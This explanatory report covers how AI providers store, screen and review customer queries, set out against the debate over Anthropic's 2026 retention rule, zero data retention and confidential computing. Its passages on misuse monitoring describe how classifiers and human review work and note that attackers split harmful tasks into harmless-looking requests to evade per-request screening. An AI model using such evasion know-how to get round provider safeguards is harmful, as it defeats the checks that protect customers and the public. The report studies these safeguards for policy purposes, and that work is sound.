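# AI Providers' Access to Customer Queries: Misuse Detection and the Power It Gives the Provider

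## What an AI provider can see of its customers' queries

Most people and businesses use frontier AI models over the internet. The company that developed the model (the provider, for example Anthropic, OpenAI or Google) runs it in a data centre, and customers send it text, files and images. A customer here is a business or developer that buys access, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets the customer's software send requests to the model. Many customers have their own end users, such as patients who use a hospital's chatbot. The query, or prompt, is everything sent to the model in a request, and the output is the model's reply.

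An AI provider can usually record and read both its customers' queries and the model's responses, because the model runs on machines that the provider controls or rents. Providers use these records to catch people who turn models to hacking, fraud or weapons work. The same records would be useful to a prying employee, a thief, a court, or a provider that competes with its own customers. How much a provider should see became a public dispute in June 2026, when Anthropic made 30 days' storage the default condition of using its most capable models (*Data retention practices for Covered Models*, 2026).

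### The path of one request

Suppose a programmer at a bank wants to fix a bug with a coding agent, a program that lets a model read files, edit them and run commands. The agent runs on the programmer's computer. It collects the programmer's instruction, some standing instructions and the source files that seem relevant, and sends them off with an API key, a secret string tied to the paying account.

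HTTPS encrypts the request as it crosses the internet, so someone who intercepts it can't read it. That protection ends when the request reaches the provider. For requests to its US and European addresses, OpenAI uses Cloudflare, a network company, to decrypt them inside the chosen region. The model needs plain text, so whoever controls the machines can read the content after decryption. The main technical exception is confidential computing, which processes data inside protected hardware designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading it.

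The query is then scored by classifiers, automated systems that rate text or images for signs of prohibited use and can work before the reply goes out. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models and others through its Foundry cloud service, scores both prompts and outputs in real time and filters them against set thresholds. The provider may also save the model's intermediate calculations so that the next request with the same opening runs faster. OpenAI may keep these calculations for up to 24 hours, encrypted, on the machines that run the model.

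OpenAI distinguishes two kinds of data that it can keep after sending a reply. Abuse monitoring logs, which it uses to enforce its rules, can contain prompts and responses. "Application state" is the data a feature needs to work, such as a conversation that the customer wants to resume, and for one of OpenAI's main interfaces it is kept for at least 30 days by default. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes a third kind, logs that belong to the developer, last up to 55 days and are separate from Google's abuse logs. Google turns these logs on by default for one common type of call in projects created since October 26, 2026.

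Stored records allow slower checks. Software can look for patterns of misuse across many requests, sessions or accounts (cross-session detection), and employees or contractors can read selected records (human review). In the process Microsoft describes for OpenAI's models, a second system uses the classifier scores to assess how often and how severely the classifiers flag a customer's traffic, and whether the behaviour looks deliberate, such as repeated attempts to trick the model past its safeguards. Another AI model then reviews a sample of the suspicious prompts, and a Microsoft employee may look at them if that model's confidence is too low.

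A coding agent rarely completes a task with a single request to the provider. The model may reply with a command to open another file, in which case the agent opens it and sends the contents in a new request. Fixing one bug can take dozens of requests.

### Content, metadata, derived data and identity

A provider accumulates four kinds of data as it handles customers' queries. Content is the query and the output. Metadata describes the request without reproducing it, and includes the time, the length and the network address it came from. Derived data is what the provider computes from content, mainly classifier scores. Account identity links the other three to a person or company through names, billing details and phone numbers.

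The distinctions matter because a promise about content often doesn't cover the other kinds of data. For instance, OpenAI lets customers choose the region where it stores their content, but not their account data, usage statistics or billing information. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), since replaced, said that Google did not use prompts from paid use to improve its products, but listed details it still collected, including the length of each prompt and response, safety-filter triggers, device identifiers and IP addresses. Identity data can also link accounts that look unrelated. OpenAI requires a phone number to verify a developer's first API key, and it accepts the same number for at most three accounts.

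Data derived from queries can reveal their content. OpenAI treats classifier results as "metadata about the business data", according to a passage of its privacy terms quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms. A classifier score contains none of the customer's words, but anyone who sees that one account's prompts scored high for malware development on three successive nights can infer a good deal about what was in them. Other derived data is even closer to the original text. For one restricted version of its Gemini 4 Argon model, Google Cloud may turn logged prompts into "anonymized shingles"; in computing, shingles are short overlapping runs of text, useful for spotting near-copies.

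### Why queries reveal more than call records or search terms

An AI query tends to contain the material the customer is working with, such as a contract, a patient's notes or a spreadsheet, and the provider also holds the answer. A telephone company's call record shows only who called whom, when and for how long. A search engine gets a few words, from which an analyst can often guess what the person was looking for.

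Coding agents are the clearest example of how much a provider can see. In the Hacker News thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a commenter called pseudosavant wrote that all traffic from such an agent "is basically your entire codebase you work on". That overstates it for a very large codebase, because an agent sends the files it opens and may never open most of them. But over a month of daily work by a whole team, the opened files could include much of the company's code. The provider also receives the configuration, the error messages and the team's discussion of what is broken.

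Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists what Google stores while CodeMender, its agent for finding and fixing security flaws, runs a scan: snippets of the customer's source code, the proposed changes, the configuration and the progress of the analysis. Google clears the code within seconds of the end of the session and the rest of the record within seven days. During the scan, the stored data amount to a partial list of the customer's security weaknesses.

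### What the default terms allow

How long a provider keeps this data depends first on how the user reaches the model. Consumer apps generally keep the most, since people expect to find their old chats. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a ChatGPT conversation stays until the user deletes it, and OpenAI then schedules it for removal within 30 days. Depending on the user's settings, OpenAI may also train on it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same 30-day period after deletion, but if the user has allowed training, Anthropic may keep the material for up to five years with identifying details removed.

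Google deletes chats in its Gemini app after 18 months unless the user picks another period. However, it keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, detached from the account, even if the user deletes the originals, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). If the user switches off the activity setting, Google stores new chats for 72 hours and uses them for training only if the user sends feedback. According to terms quoted by ConductAtlas, Microsoft may train on conversations with its consumer assistant, Copilot, in some markets unless the user opts out.

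Businesses get tighter terms. Providers generally store API data for about 30 days and don't train on it without permission, but they differ on what they do after a classifier flags something. Anthropic has the longest published retention periods. Under its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, it may keep flagged content for two years and the classifier's scores for seven. It can therefore hold a score for five years after deleting the text, when nobody can check whether the score was right.

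| Business access | Ordinary content | Flagged content | Who may read it | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Same logs; longer if law or protection from harm requires | Authorised employees and specialised contractors | Only if the customer opts in |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Content up to 2 years, scores up to 7 | For the most capable models, a small group of approved reviewers | Not on records kept under the June 2026 rule |
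| Google Cloud, most Gemini models | No abuse log unless flagged | Up to 90 days | Authorised Google employees | Only with permission |
| Microsoft Foundry, OpenAI models | No abuse log unless flagged | A sample, for human review | Authorised Microsoft employees | Only with permission |

The table's OpenAI entry on who can read queries comes from a clause that ConductAtlas captured in July 2026, which limits employee access to engineering support, abuse investigations and legal compliance. The Google entry applies to customers on the standard online terms; those with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from this logging by default. Microsoft's current terms don't specify how many days it stores queries, though a reply on Microsoft Q&A (2025) put it at up to 30. When developers use the Gemini API directly, outside Google's cloud platform, Google logs their paid prompts for "a limited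 period of time" to detect abuse, under its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*. As an exception to its training rule, Google charges developers up to 50% less for some models if they let it train on their traffic.

### Access through a cloud reseller

Many large companies buy models through a cloud company they already use, so their queries also pass through that company. On Amazon Bedrock, the model marketplace of Amazon Web Services (AWS), how much traffic is kept depends on the model. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, two of the models under Anthropic's June rule, but exempts customers in one safeguards programme until December 31, 2026.

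Suppose a bank sends 100,000 requests in a month and the classifier flags 50. Under the OpenAI arrangement, AWS keeps only those 50 exchanges, each of which looked suspicious on its own. If an attacker split a job into requests that each looked harmless, AWS has no record of them to investigate. Under the Fable arrangement, AWS keeps all 100,000 exchanges. An investigator, or anyone else who gains access, can search them for patterns that nobody had thought of when the requests arrived.

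In both cases AWS keeps the records and does not pass them to the model's developer. AWS is less clear about what its own staff may review. One of its pages allows human review of flagged Fable traffic, while AWS's *Data retention* allows review "on any request". Customers can set their accounts to zero retention, but Bedrock then refuses their requests to Fable. Older Claude models such as Opus 4.8 work under any retention setting, and AWS keeps none of their traffic.

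Elsewhere, the developer may have more access to the data than the cloud company's branding suggests. Microsoft does not make prompts to OpenAI's models on Foundry available to OpenAI. But Anthropic itself operates Claude on Foundry, on either Microsoft's infrastructure or its own, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Flagged content can go to Anthropic's reviewers even when the customer has picked the Microsoft-hosted option. InfoQ (2026) quoted a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, bars Claude on Foundry because of how Anthropic handles data there. The position on Google's cloud is unclear. Anthropic's policy is that the retained data stays with Google, but Google's documentation still has a line requiring customers of Claude Fable 5 to enable sharing with Anthropic.

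### What zero data retention leaves in place

Customers with confidential material can ask for zero data retention (ZDR), an agreement that the provider will not store their queries and outputs after processing, except in stated cases. Providers grant it case by case. OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it will not retain prompts or responses and that its staff cannot review them (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026).

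ZDR limits what the provider stores, but the provider's machines still process the text, and the instant classifiers still run on every request. Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results even under ZDR to enforce its usage policy. OpenAI also scans images for child sexual abuse material and, even under ZDR, keeps any that its classifier flags so that a person can check them, because the law requires it to report apparent cases.

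Beyond this, the agreements differ. Anthropic reserves the right to keep content where it needs to combat misuse, and its ZDR terms for Claude Code, its coding agent, let it keep flagged sessions for up to two years. OpenAI has no such general exception for flagged text, but it can withdraw ZDR for particular models and customers, with written notice, if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep and read what its classifiers flag. Google Cloud uses the term most loosely. It may log prompts and responses for its restricted Argon model for up to 30 days, yet it describes this as meeting ZDR standards for customers with master agreements, on the grounds that the logs are stored in the customer's own cloud environment and Google has no right to have people read them.

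Some ordinary features are also exceptions to zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic keeps a file uploaded for reuse until the customer deletes it, even under ZDR. Google keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days when a customer has the model draw on Google Maps, and the customer can't turn this off. An employer's agreement doesn't cover a developer who signs in to Claude Code with a personal account. A company that has signed up for ZDR therefore still has to check which model, features and login its staff are using.

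### Four positions

The disagreement over how much a provider should see has settled into roughly four positions.

- Providers should keep queries for a limited time and let a few approved employees read what automated systems flag, because, as Anthropic argues, some attacks become visible only across many requests.
- Providers should keep no record that they can read, a view that appeals to customers with strict duties of confidentiality and that gained attention when Microsoft resisted Anthropic's rule, as reported in PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*.
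- Automated systems should search for misuse in records that the customer controls and send the provider only a limited alert, which is the design that OpenAI previewed in August 2026.
- Law should restrict what anyone may do with the records, and outsiders should inspect whether providers comply, since a company's own promises can change and can give way to a court order, such as the one OpenAI had to explain to its users during its dispute with The New York Times.

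Much of the disagreement over whether providers should store customer queries is about facts. The case for storing them depends on how often they reveal serious misuse that instant screening misses. The risk depends on how often insiders and intruders have abused stored communications, whether providers use what they see for their own ends, and what courts, police and governments can make a provider hand over.

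## The case for keeping queries and letting provider staff review them

Supporters of retention argue that only the provider can spot patterns of misuse across customers, because only it receives all their queries. A bank can monitor its own staff and software, but it can't tell that odd requests on its account today resemble requests from three other accounts last week. The provider can make that comparison only if it keeps exchanges after the reply has gone out.

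Comparing requests matters because someone can split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. Anthropic gives state-sponsored espionage and data extortion campaigns as examples of misuse that its classifiers can detect only by analyzing many requests together. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse runs over several sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and then discarding it isn't enough. OpenAI agrees about the problem but proposes a different remedy. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, told reporters that with more capable models the risk often emerges over multiple interactions, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

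### Stolen keys and late discoveries

Customers benefit from the provider's monitoring when their credentials are stolen. If a thief copies a hospital's API key, the thief's requests come from a paying account with a clean history, and any one of them could be routine work. The provider can detect the theft only by noticing a change, such as new subjects, new hours or a higher volume than the hospital has ever reached, and for that it needs a record of the account's earlier use.

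Anthropic described real cases of this in its August 2026 report on the risks its models pose. Attackers had used compromised accounts and keys against customers' own systems, employees and clients, and Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, treats this as the more grounded part of Anthropic's case and points out that, without the AI framing, it is the standard argument for keeping logs in any security programme.

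A provider could do some of that detection after deleting the text of queries, using only metadata: their hours, volume and network addresses. The text also shows whether the subject of the queries has changed, which helps to distinguish an intruder from a hospital that has launched a busy new service. It's unclear how much the text helped to detect Anthropic's "several" attacks, because metadata alone might have exposed some of them.

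Stored text also lets a provider look for misuse that its real-time screening may have missed. From May 2025 to April 2026, a wrong setting left Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biology switched off for roughly 50,000 contractors, who produced about 133 million exchanges while giving feedback on its models. The same setting switched off the record of classifier flags, so Anthropic had no list of suspicious exchanges. But it had kept the transcripts, so it could run a new classifier over them. Apart from deliberate safety tests, the classifier flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in those.

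These were contractors' conversations, but the reasoning also applies to customers' conversations. The case also shows that keeping transcripts doesn't ensure a provider will spot a problem quickly, since Anthropic had them throughout and still took eleven months to notice the gap. In a second failure on the same platforms, a few contractors obtained a key that gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and shut off the access within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

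### An idea from before the chatbots

Academics proposed this kind of monitoring when commercial AI services mostly offered image recognition, translation and speech. In *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable ‘Artificial Intelligence as a Service’*, Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020) worried that anyone could buy powerful tools in a few clicks while the seller had little idea what the buyer was building. They argued that an AI provider has more responsibility than a company that just rents out computers, because the provider's model does part of the work and the provider profits from it.

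In their design, one component gathers data about each customer's requests. Much of this data already exists because providers bill by the request. A second component checks the data against "misuse indicators". For face recognition, a high volume of requests covering many different faces might indicate surveillance of a population, and repeated searches for one face might mean the customer is tracking that person. To catch unforeseen dangers, the provider would compare a customer's current behaviour with its past behaviour and with that of other customers.

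Javadi and colleagues stressed that an indicator only points to possible misuse, and they expected some customers to refuse monitoring. They also saw two problems under European law at the time. A provider that monitored personal data would probably take on legal duties of its own, and for sensitive data it would probably need explicit consent from the people concerned, whom it couldn't identify without first processing the data. It could also lose its protection from liability for customers' illegal activity, which depended partly on not knowing about that activity. Providers might therefore prefer not to monitor.

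Several of the 2020 indicators needed only counts of requests and faces. With a language model, the evidence of misuse is often in the text, so using the same approach means reading what customers write much more closely.

### The rule of June 9, 2026

Anthropic turned the argument into policy in the first half of 2026. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), the company had planned an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards, and its leadership had the report by April 2. The new rule took effect on June 9, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable is open to the public and has extra safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is available only to approved partners.

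The rule applies to "covered models", which Anthropic's *Covered Models* (2026) defines as models whose abilities are a substantial step beyond earlier ones and create elevated risk if misused. Anthropic decides which models qualify. It added the 5.1 versions of Fable and Mythos on August 31 and the 5.2 versions on November 9, bringing the list to six models.

For these models, Anthropic requires storage of all prompts and outputs, whether or not they look suspicious. One of its pages gives the period as 30 days and another as at least 30 days. The requirement applies on every platform that offers the models, but Anthropic keeps only the records from its own API and from Claude Platform on AWS, a version of that service available through Amazon. Under Anthropic's policy, AWS and Google keep the records from their own clouds. *The Fable 5 Shutdown*, by privacypointers, relays reports that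 contradict this policy, according to which data leaves AWS once a customer turns retention on. Splitting a single model's records among several companies weakens the claim that the provider can compare activity across all customers.

Most customers noticed no difference, because Anthropic already stored consumer chats and ordinary API traffic. The change affected organisations with ZDR. The research firm Forrester warned at launch, in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), that the rule overrides existing ZDR agreements for this traffic and has no opt-out. But storage begins only after an administrator turns it on for a particular workspace or sets up a separate subscription on Microsoft's cloud, and the organisation's other workspaces keep ZDR. Lutkus (2026) explains in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* that Anthropic's servers reject requests for Fable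 5 from organisations that still have ZDR. Those organisations can keep using older Claude models under their existing terms.

Anthropic has since softened the rule. Eligible customers can use Fable with ZDR for their own internal business applications until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that can keep the records in the customer's own cloud, is ready. Anthropic can withdraw this exemption, for example after misuse. The exemption is in tension with the argument from stolen keys. Anthropic introduced it for organisations whose privacy or regulatory duties make retention difficult, including banks and hospitals, whose keys a thief would particularly want. While the exemption lasts, Anthropic won't have stored text from some of the accounts that retention was meant to protect.

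### From a request to a ban

Most of the monitoring process is older than the rule. Anthropic described the layers of this process in October 2024, in plans attached to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework introduced in Anthropic (2023).

The instant classifiers score the prompt first, then the output as the model writes it. On Fable 5, if a classifier detects a risky request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system can pass the request to a less capable model, Opus 4.8, and notify the user. Forrester reported Anthropic's estimate that this happens in under 5% of sessions, including some where the request was harmless.

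The exchange then goes into storage, where slower systems can examine it without keeping the customer waiting. In the 2024 plan, a small, cheap model would scan the text and pass anything suspicious to a more capable one. The June rule gives these systems 30 days of traffic to compare. Their findings can also improve the instant classifiers. The 2024 plan provided for this, and Forrester lists fewer false alarms among the rule's purposes. Anthropic promises to use the records only for safety and not to train new Claude models on them.

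The automated systems flag worrying patterns. A flag can exempt the material from deletion at 30 days and allow a human reviewer to read it. Anthropic involves people because they can confirm real misuse and clear false alarms.

False alarms are likely to be common because misuse is rare. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 100 are planning something serious. Its software catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. That makes about 1,090 flagged accounts, of which only one in twelve is guilty. Without human review, the provider would either ban about 1,000 innocent customers or ignore the alarms. Provider staff can find the 90 by reviewing the flagged accounts, but they then read material from those 1,000 innocent customers as well.

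A second automated filter can reduce the amount that people read, but it may also discard real cases. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's review of the August document, discusses figures from Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's AI use. The second filter cut false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it discarded most of the true alarms. About 50 of the remaining records reach a human researcher each week.

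Once a reviewer confirms misuse, the right response depends on whether the account holder is responsible. The provider can ban a criminal's own account, but it should warn a hospital whose API key was stolen so that the hospital can cancel the key. Providers also share some cases with outsiders. After the cyber operations covered in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), the company shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where it thought this appropriate.

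Many of Anthropic's reports about child sexual abuse material don't depend on a month of history, because they come from fingerprint matching, which works on one file at a time. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 12,614 reports after uploads matched the digital fingerprints of known material, 2,018 after a classifier picked out new material, and 193 about other offences such as grooming.

Banned users can appeal. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic counted about 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals, or roughly 3%. Either accurate bans or cursory reviews could explain that low rate. Reviewers need evidence of what the user did to decide an appeal fairly, which is another argument for keeping queries.

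### Who may read the record, and when it goes

Customers who accept this reasoning still have to trust the people with access. Anthropic says that none of its staff can read the retained conversations by default. It says that a small set of approved reviewers can access them through a controlled path, and that a tamper-proof log, which the reviewers can't suppress, records every access. Lutkus adds that the reviewers' tools prevent export and download.

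Anthropic automatically deletes data after 30 days, except for flagged material and records the law requires it to keep, which it says are rare cases. Under its general terms, it can keep flagged content for up to two years. The material kept longest is therefore what automated checks rated most suspicious, and it may include false alarms, such as a security team's legitimate work on weaknesses in its own systems.

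Anthropic set out the technical design in a white paper, *Security and Privacy Design of Anthropic Retention and Review*, which it published in its Trust Center. According to Forrester, the paper covers what the data is used for, how it is protected and when Anthropic keeps records beyond 30 days. In July, Anthropic's public page about the rule referred readers to the paper twice, but the current version doesn't mention it.

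Anthropic's public wording leaves the company some discretion, because it gives an automated flag as one "example" of what can lead to human review without listing the others. Lutkus also noticed that Anthropic said it had "instituted" logging of human access, and asked whether the company had tracked such access before.

A log that reviewers can't alter makes it hard for an employee to hide prying, if someone else reads the log. It is less useful for judging whether a reviewer had a good reason to open a record. Anthropic offers eligible organisations their own audit logs of access, which is a stronger check because the customer knows which projects are sensitive and has a strong reason to complain. Logging also has to be turned on, and in the contractor case, the logging of classifier flags was off for most of a year before Anthropic noticed.

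### What the cost to Anthropic proves

In its August risk report, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule, and that it would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", as Axios quotes it.

This is good evidence that Anthropic believes its own argument, because it had easier ways to look careful and has promised not to use the records for training. But the rule also benefits the company. thezvi notes that Anthropic counts the retention policy among the good effects of its frontier work when weighing them against the harm of speeding up AI development. Limits on ZDR may also protect its products from distillation, in which a rival trains a model on Claude's outputs. rud.is lists those limits among the measures that make a model's abilities harder to extract.

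Even if Anthropic is sincere, it could be wrong about whether the rule works. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how many serious attacks the stored records exposed that instant screening had missed, and how many innocent customers' records people read in the process. An outsider can't get these numbers from the September threat report, because Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos in the period it covered, which ended in August. There had also been little time to test the rule, since Anthropic withdrew both models on June 12 after a US export-control order, and Fable didn't return until July 1.

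Anthropic's worry about competitors applies to safety as well as sales. If another company offers a similar model without storing queries, a determined attacker can use that one instead. According to the rud.is post, GLM 5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5 and is available without Mythos's restrictions. Retention by one provider can still protect its customers when someone steals their keys, but it will do much less to reduce the total number of attacks while attackers can switch to another provider.

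## The case for keeping no record that the provider can read

If the provider never makes a record, an employee can't browse it, a thief can't steal it, a court can't demand it, and the provider's next management can't find a new use for it. The safeguards around Anthropic's 30-day store, such as approved reviewers and access logs, reduce some of these risks, but someone has to apply them correctly for as long as the data exists.

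A promise not to train on a customer's data is weaker than a promise not to hold it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* (2026), an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, argues that the difference matters to regulated businesses such as hospitals and banks. A provider that promises only not to train on data may still hold data that an intruder could steal or a court could demand. When a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs, OpenAI said the order didn't affect its zero-data-retention customers, because it had never held their data.

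Privacy advocates make a similar argument for individuals. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal, says chat assistants are a technology that "actively invites confession" (*Moxie Marlinspike has a privacy-conscious alternative to ChatGPT*). He compares a chatbot with advertising to a therapist paid to sell you things.

### How customers reacted to the June rule

The day after Fable 5's release, The Verge's *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns* reported that Microsoft's staff couldn't select the model in their internal version of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Microsoft had already begun offering Fable 5 to customers, and its staff could still use the other Claude models, which ran under ZDR. Juby Babu reported for Reuters that Microsoft had told employees its lawyers were evaluating the new terms, and that the concerns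 centred on customer data and confidential information. Babu's story relied on The Verge, whose sources were unnamed, and neither Microsoft nor Anthropic immediately answered Reuters' questions. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* described the restriction as temporary.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs reasoning tests that are meant to measure whether an AI model can work out something new. The tests lose their value if a developer trains on the questions, so ARC Prize's testing policy requires ZDR from every provider whose models it tests. It therefore declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, and said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), also in The Batch. It declined despite Anthropic's promise not to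 train on the records. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists scores for Fable 5 on two of the foundation's three tests. Given its policy, that suggests Anthropic has since granted it ZDR.

Regulated businesses had more practical complaints. In September, Anthropic wrote that many customers "found it difficult to use models with data retention", after consulting more than 100 of them, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. A company that trusts a new supplier with its data has to notify its own customers and update its contracts. Many companies must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Their own reviewers have the training and clearance to read such material, which Anthropic's reviewers lack.

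Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that financial, health and legal firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). As a general statement this is too strong, because the GDPR lets a company pass personal data to a supplier under a suitable contract, and many businesses already accept 30 days' storage on ordinary API terms.

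It's hard to say how many customers stayed away. The Batch says "many businesses" declined to use Fable 5 but gives no figure. Anthropic's quick start on an alternative is better evidence. In a Reuters story carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd, a source said on August 20, when the rule was ten weeks old, that changes to it had been in development for months.

However, many of these customers objected to the provider holding and reading the logs, not to the logs themselves. Banks already monitor their own staff and log what they do. Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief at Wells Fargo, welcomed a design that keeps the bank's logs in an environment the bank manages, under its own encryption keys, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

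### A promise not to store and an inability to read

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a promise, and a provider can decline to make it for some models, as Anthropic did in June for its best new ones. Even a provider that means to keep its promise can break it through a bug or a forgotten debugging log. ARC Prize expects "limited leakage" of its questions over time despite its ZDR agreements, so it calls that set of questions "semi-private" and releases a new version of the test roughly every year.

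Some engineers want to make it technically impossible for the provider to read the text. The *Confidential Computing Primer* from Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, explains that a running program's data normally sits unencrypted in the computer's memory, where anyone with privileged access to the machine can read it. Confidential computing prevents this with a protected area of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment or enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that stay inside the chip and isolates it from the rest of the system.

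Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that works on such mechanisms, argues in the abstract of a conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, that they give stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone.

### How confidential computing handles a request

In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025) describe a way to hold a private conversation with a model in the cloud. They built it around the enclave on Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to run AI models. They write that other privacy techniques either make the answers worse or run several orders of magnitude slower.

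1. The user's device and the enclave agree on a secret key for this conversation. Each picks a random number, sends the other a value computed from it, and combines its own number with the value it receives. Both arrive at the same key, but an eavesdropper who sees the two values can't feasibly work it out.
2. The enclave proves what it is, a step known as remote attestation. The chip signs a statement that it is a genuine H100 running in its confidential mode, and the device checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. In many systems the statement also includes a fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. The device compares this with the fingerprint it expects and stops if they differ.
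3. The device encrypts the query with the shared key and sends it. The provider's network and ordinary servers handle only scrambled text. Each message carries a signature and a number used only once, so nobody can alter a message or replay an old one unnoticed.
4. The enclave decrypts the query, runs the model, encrypts the reply with the same key and sends it back.

The signed statement also has to cover the key exchange. Otherwise a dishonest operator could show the user a genuine chip's statement, agree on a key with the user in the chip's place, and read everything.

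Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is harmless. A program that copied every query to the provider's disk would also have a fingerprint, and the chip would sign that fingerprint too. The fingerprint is useful only if someone the user trusts has inspected the program.

### Two working examples

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* states that the data must be available to nobody but the user, "not even to Apple staff, not even during active processing", and that the system must keep no trace of it after replying. Apple promised to publish the software for every version it puts into service. Users' devices send data only to machines that can prove they are running publicly listed software, according to a passage quoted by 9to5Mac, an Apple news site.

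Apple also removed the tools that engineers normally use to look inside a running server. The machines have no remote command line or debugging tools and will not load code that would add them, according to a passage quoted by the blogger Gruber (2024). A summary of a talk at the conference AI Engineer says the principle is to remove prohibited capabilities "rather than merely forbid their use". Apple also requires that it be hard for an attacker to target one user, for instance by steering that person's requests to a machine the attacker has compromised.

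The security firm Trail of Bits called Apple's design far better than many existing ones. But the firm's *PCC* (2024) pointed out that Apple can keep its promise to retain nothing only if the system just runs models. If Apple also trained models on the data there, it would have to retain some of it.

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. It had previously run only on Apple's own chips and infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers*. The new version combines Nvidia and Intel processors with a Google security chip, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Users now have to trust hardware from three more companies, and a flaw in any of it might expose their data. But no single company now designs the chips, runs the building and writes the software, which may make it harder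 for one of them to cheat alone.

Marlinspike's answer to the problem is Confer, an open-source AI assistant. Goodin (2026) reported in *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did* that it aims to make conversations unreadable to its operator, hackers and the police. The user's device generates and stores the encryption key, and the model runs in an enclave that uses remote attestation. People "with the know-how" can check the code, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal's founder is building a private chatbot*, but everyone else has to trust that somebody competent has done so.

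Users of either service must also trust the chip makers. Researchers have broken earlier generations of protected hardware, in some cases after getting physical access to the machine. Users must trust the app on their device too, because it handles the text before encryption and carries out the checks. A malicious update could skip those checks. The operator can usually still see when a request arrives and roughly how long it is.

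A frontier provider would find some of this harder than Apple or Confer did. It is unlikely to publish its safety classifiers, because attackers could study them for weaknesses, but outsiders can't vouch for classifiers they haven't seen. Selected auditors could inspect them in private, but customers would then have to trust the auditors, who would have to repeat the inspection whenever the classifiers changed. Tetali lists software updates among the open challenges. Appeals are another, because a provider that bans an account after an enclave flags it may have no text to review when the customer protests.

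### Catching abuse without reading messages

A provider that keeps no readable record can still detect misuse that shows up in a single request, which partly answers the main objection, that misuse would go unseen. A classifier can run inside the enclave, score the query and refuse it without leaving a record for staff to read. But the provider can no longer go back over old traffic, so it loses most of the cross-session detection that Anthropic's rule is for.

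Messaging companies have faced a similar problem. End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message, and governments have long complained that this stops companies from acting against abuse. Pfefferkorn (2022), in *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, asked online services how they detect abuse. She called a method "content dependent" if the provider must be able to open users' messages and files at will, and "content oblivious" if it does not. Metadata analysis is content oblivious by this definition. So are user reports, because the provider learns of the abuse from someone else, even though its staff then see the reported message.

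Between April and June 2021, Pfefferkorn sent the survey to 58 current and former staff of more than 50 organisations. She analysed answers from 13 people at 11 of them and counted each person as one provider. The services ranged from Lobste.rs, a link-sharing site with about 2,000 monthly users, to WhatsApp, with about two billion.

All 13 providers used abuse reports from users or outsiders. Ten used human review of content, nine used metadata and nine scanned content automatically. Pfefferkorn then asked which of three methods (scanning, metadata or user reports) was most useful against each of 12 kinds of abuse. User reports came first for nine. Scanning was the clear first choice only for child sexual abuse imagery, where seven providers chose it and two chose user reports. The other two kinds, spam and child exploitation such as grooming, were ties.

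Some of the 13 didn't scan content, so they had little reason to rate scanning highly. It is fairer to compare only the nine that did. The table shows how many of those nine found each method most useful, for seven of the 12 kinds of abuse.

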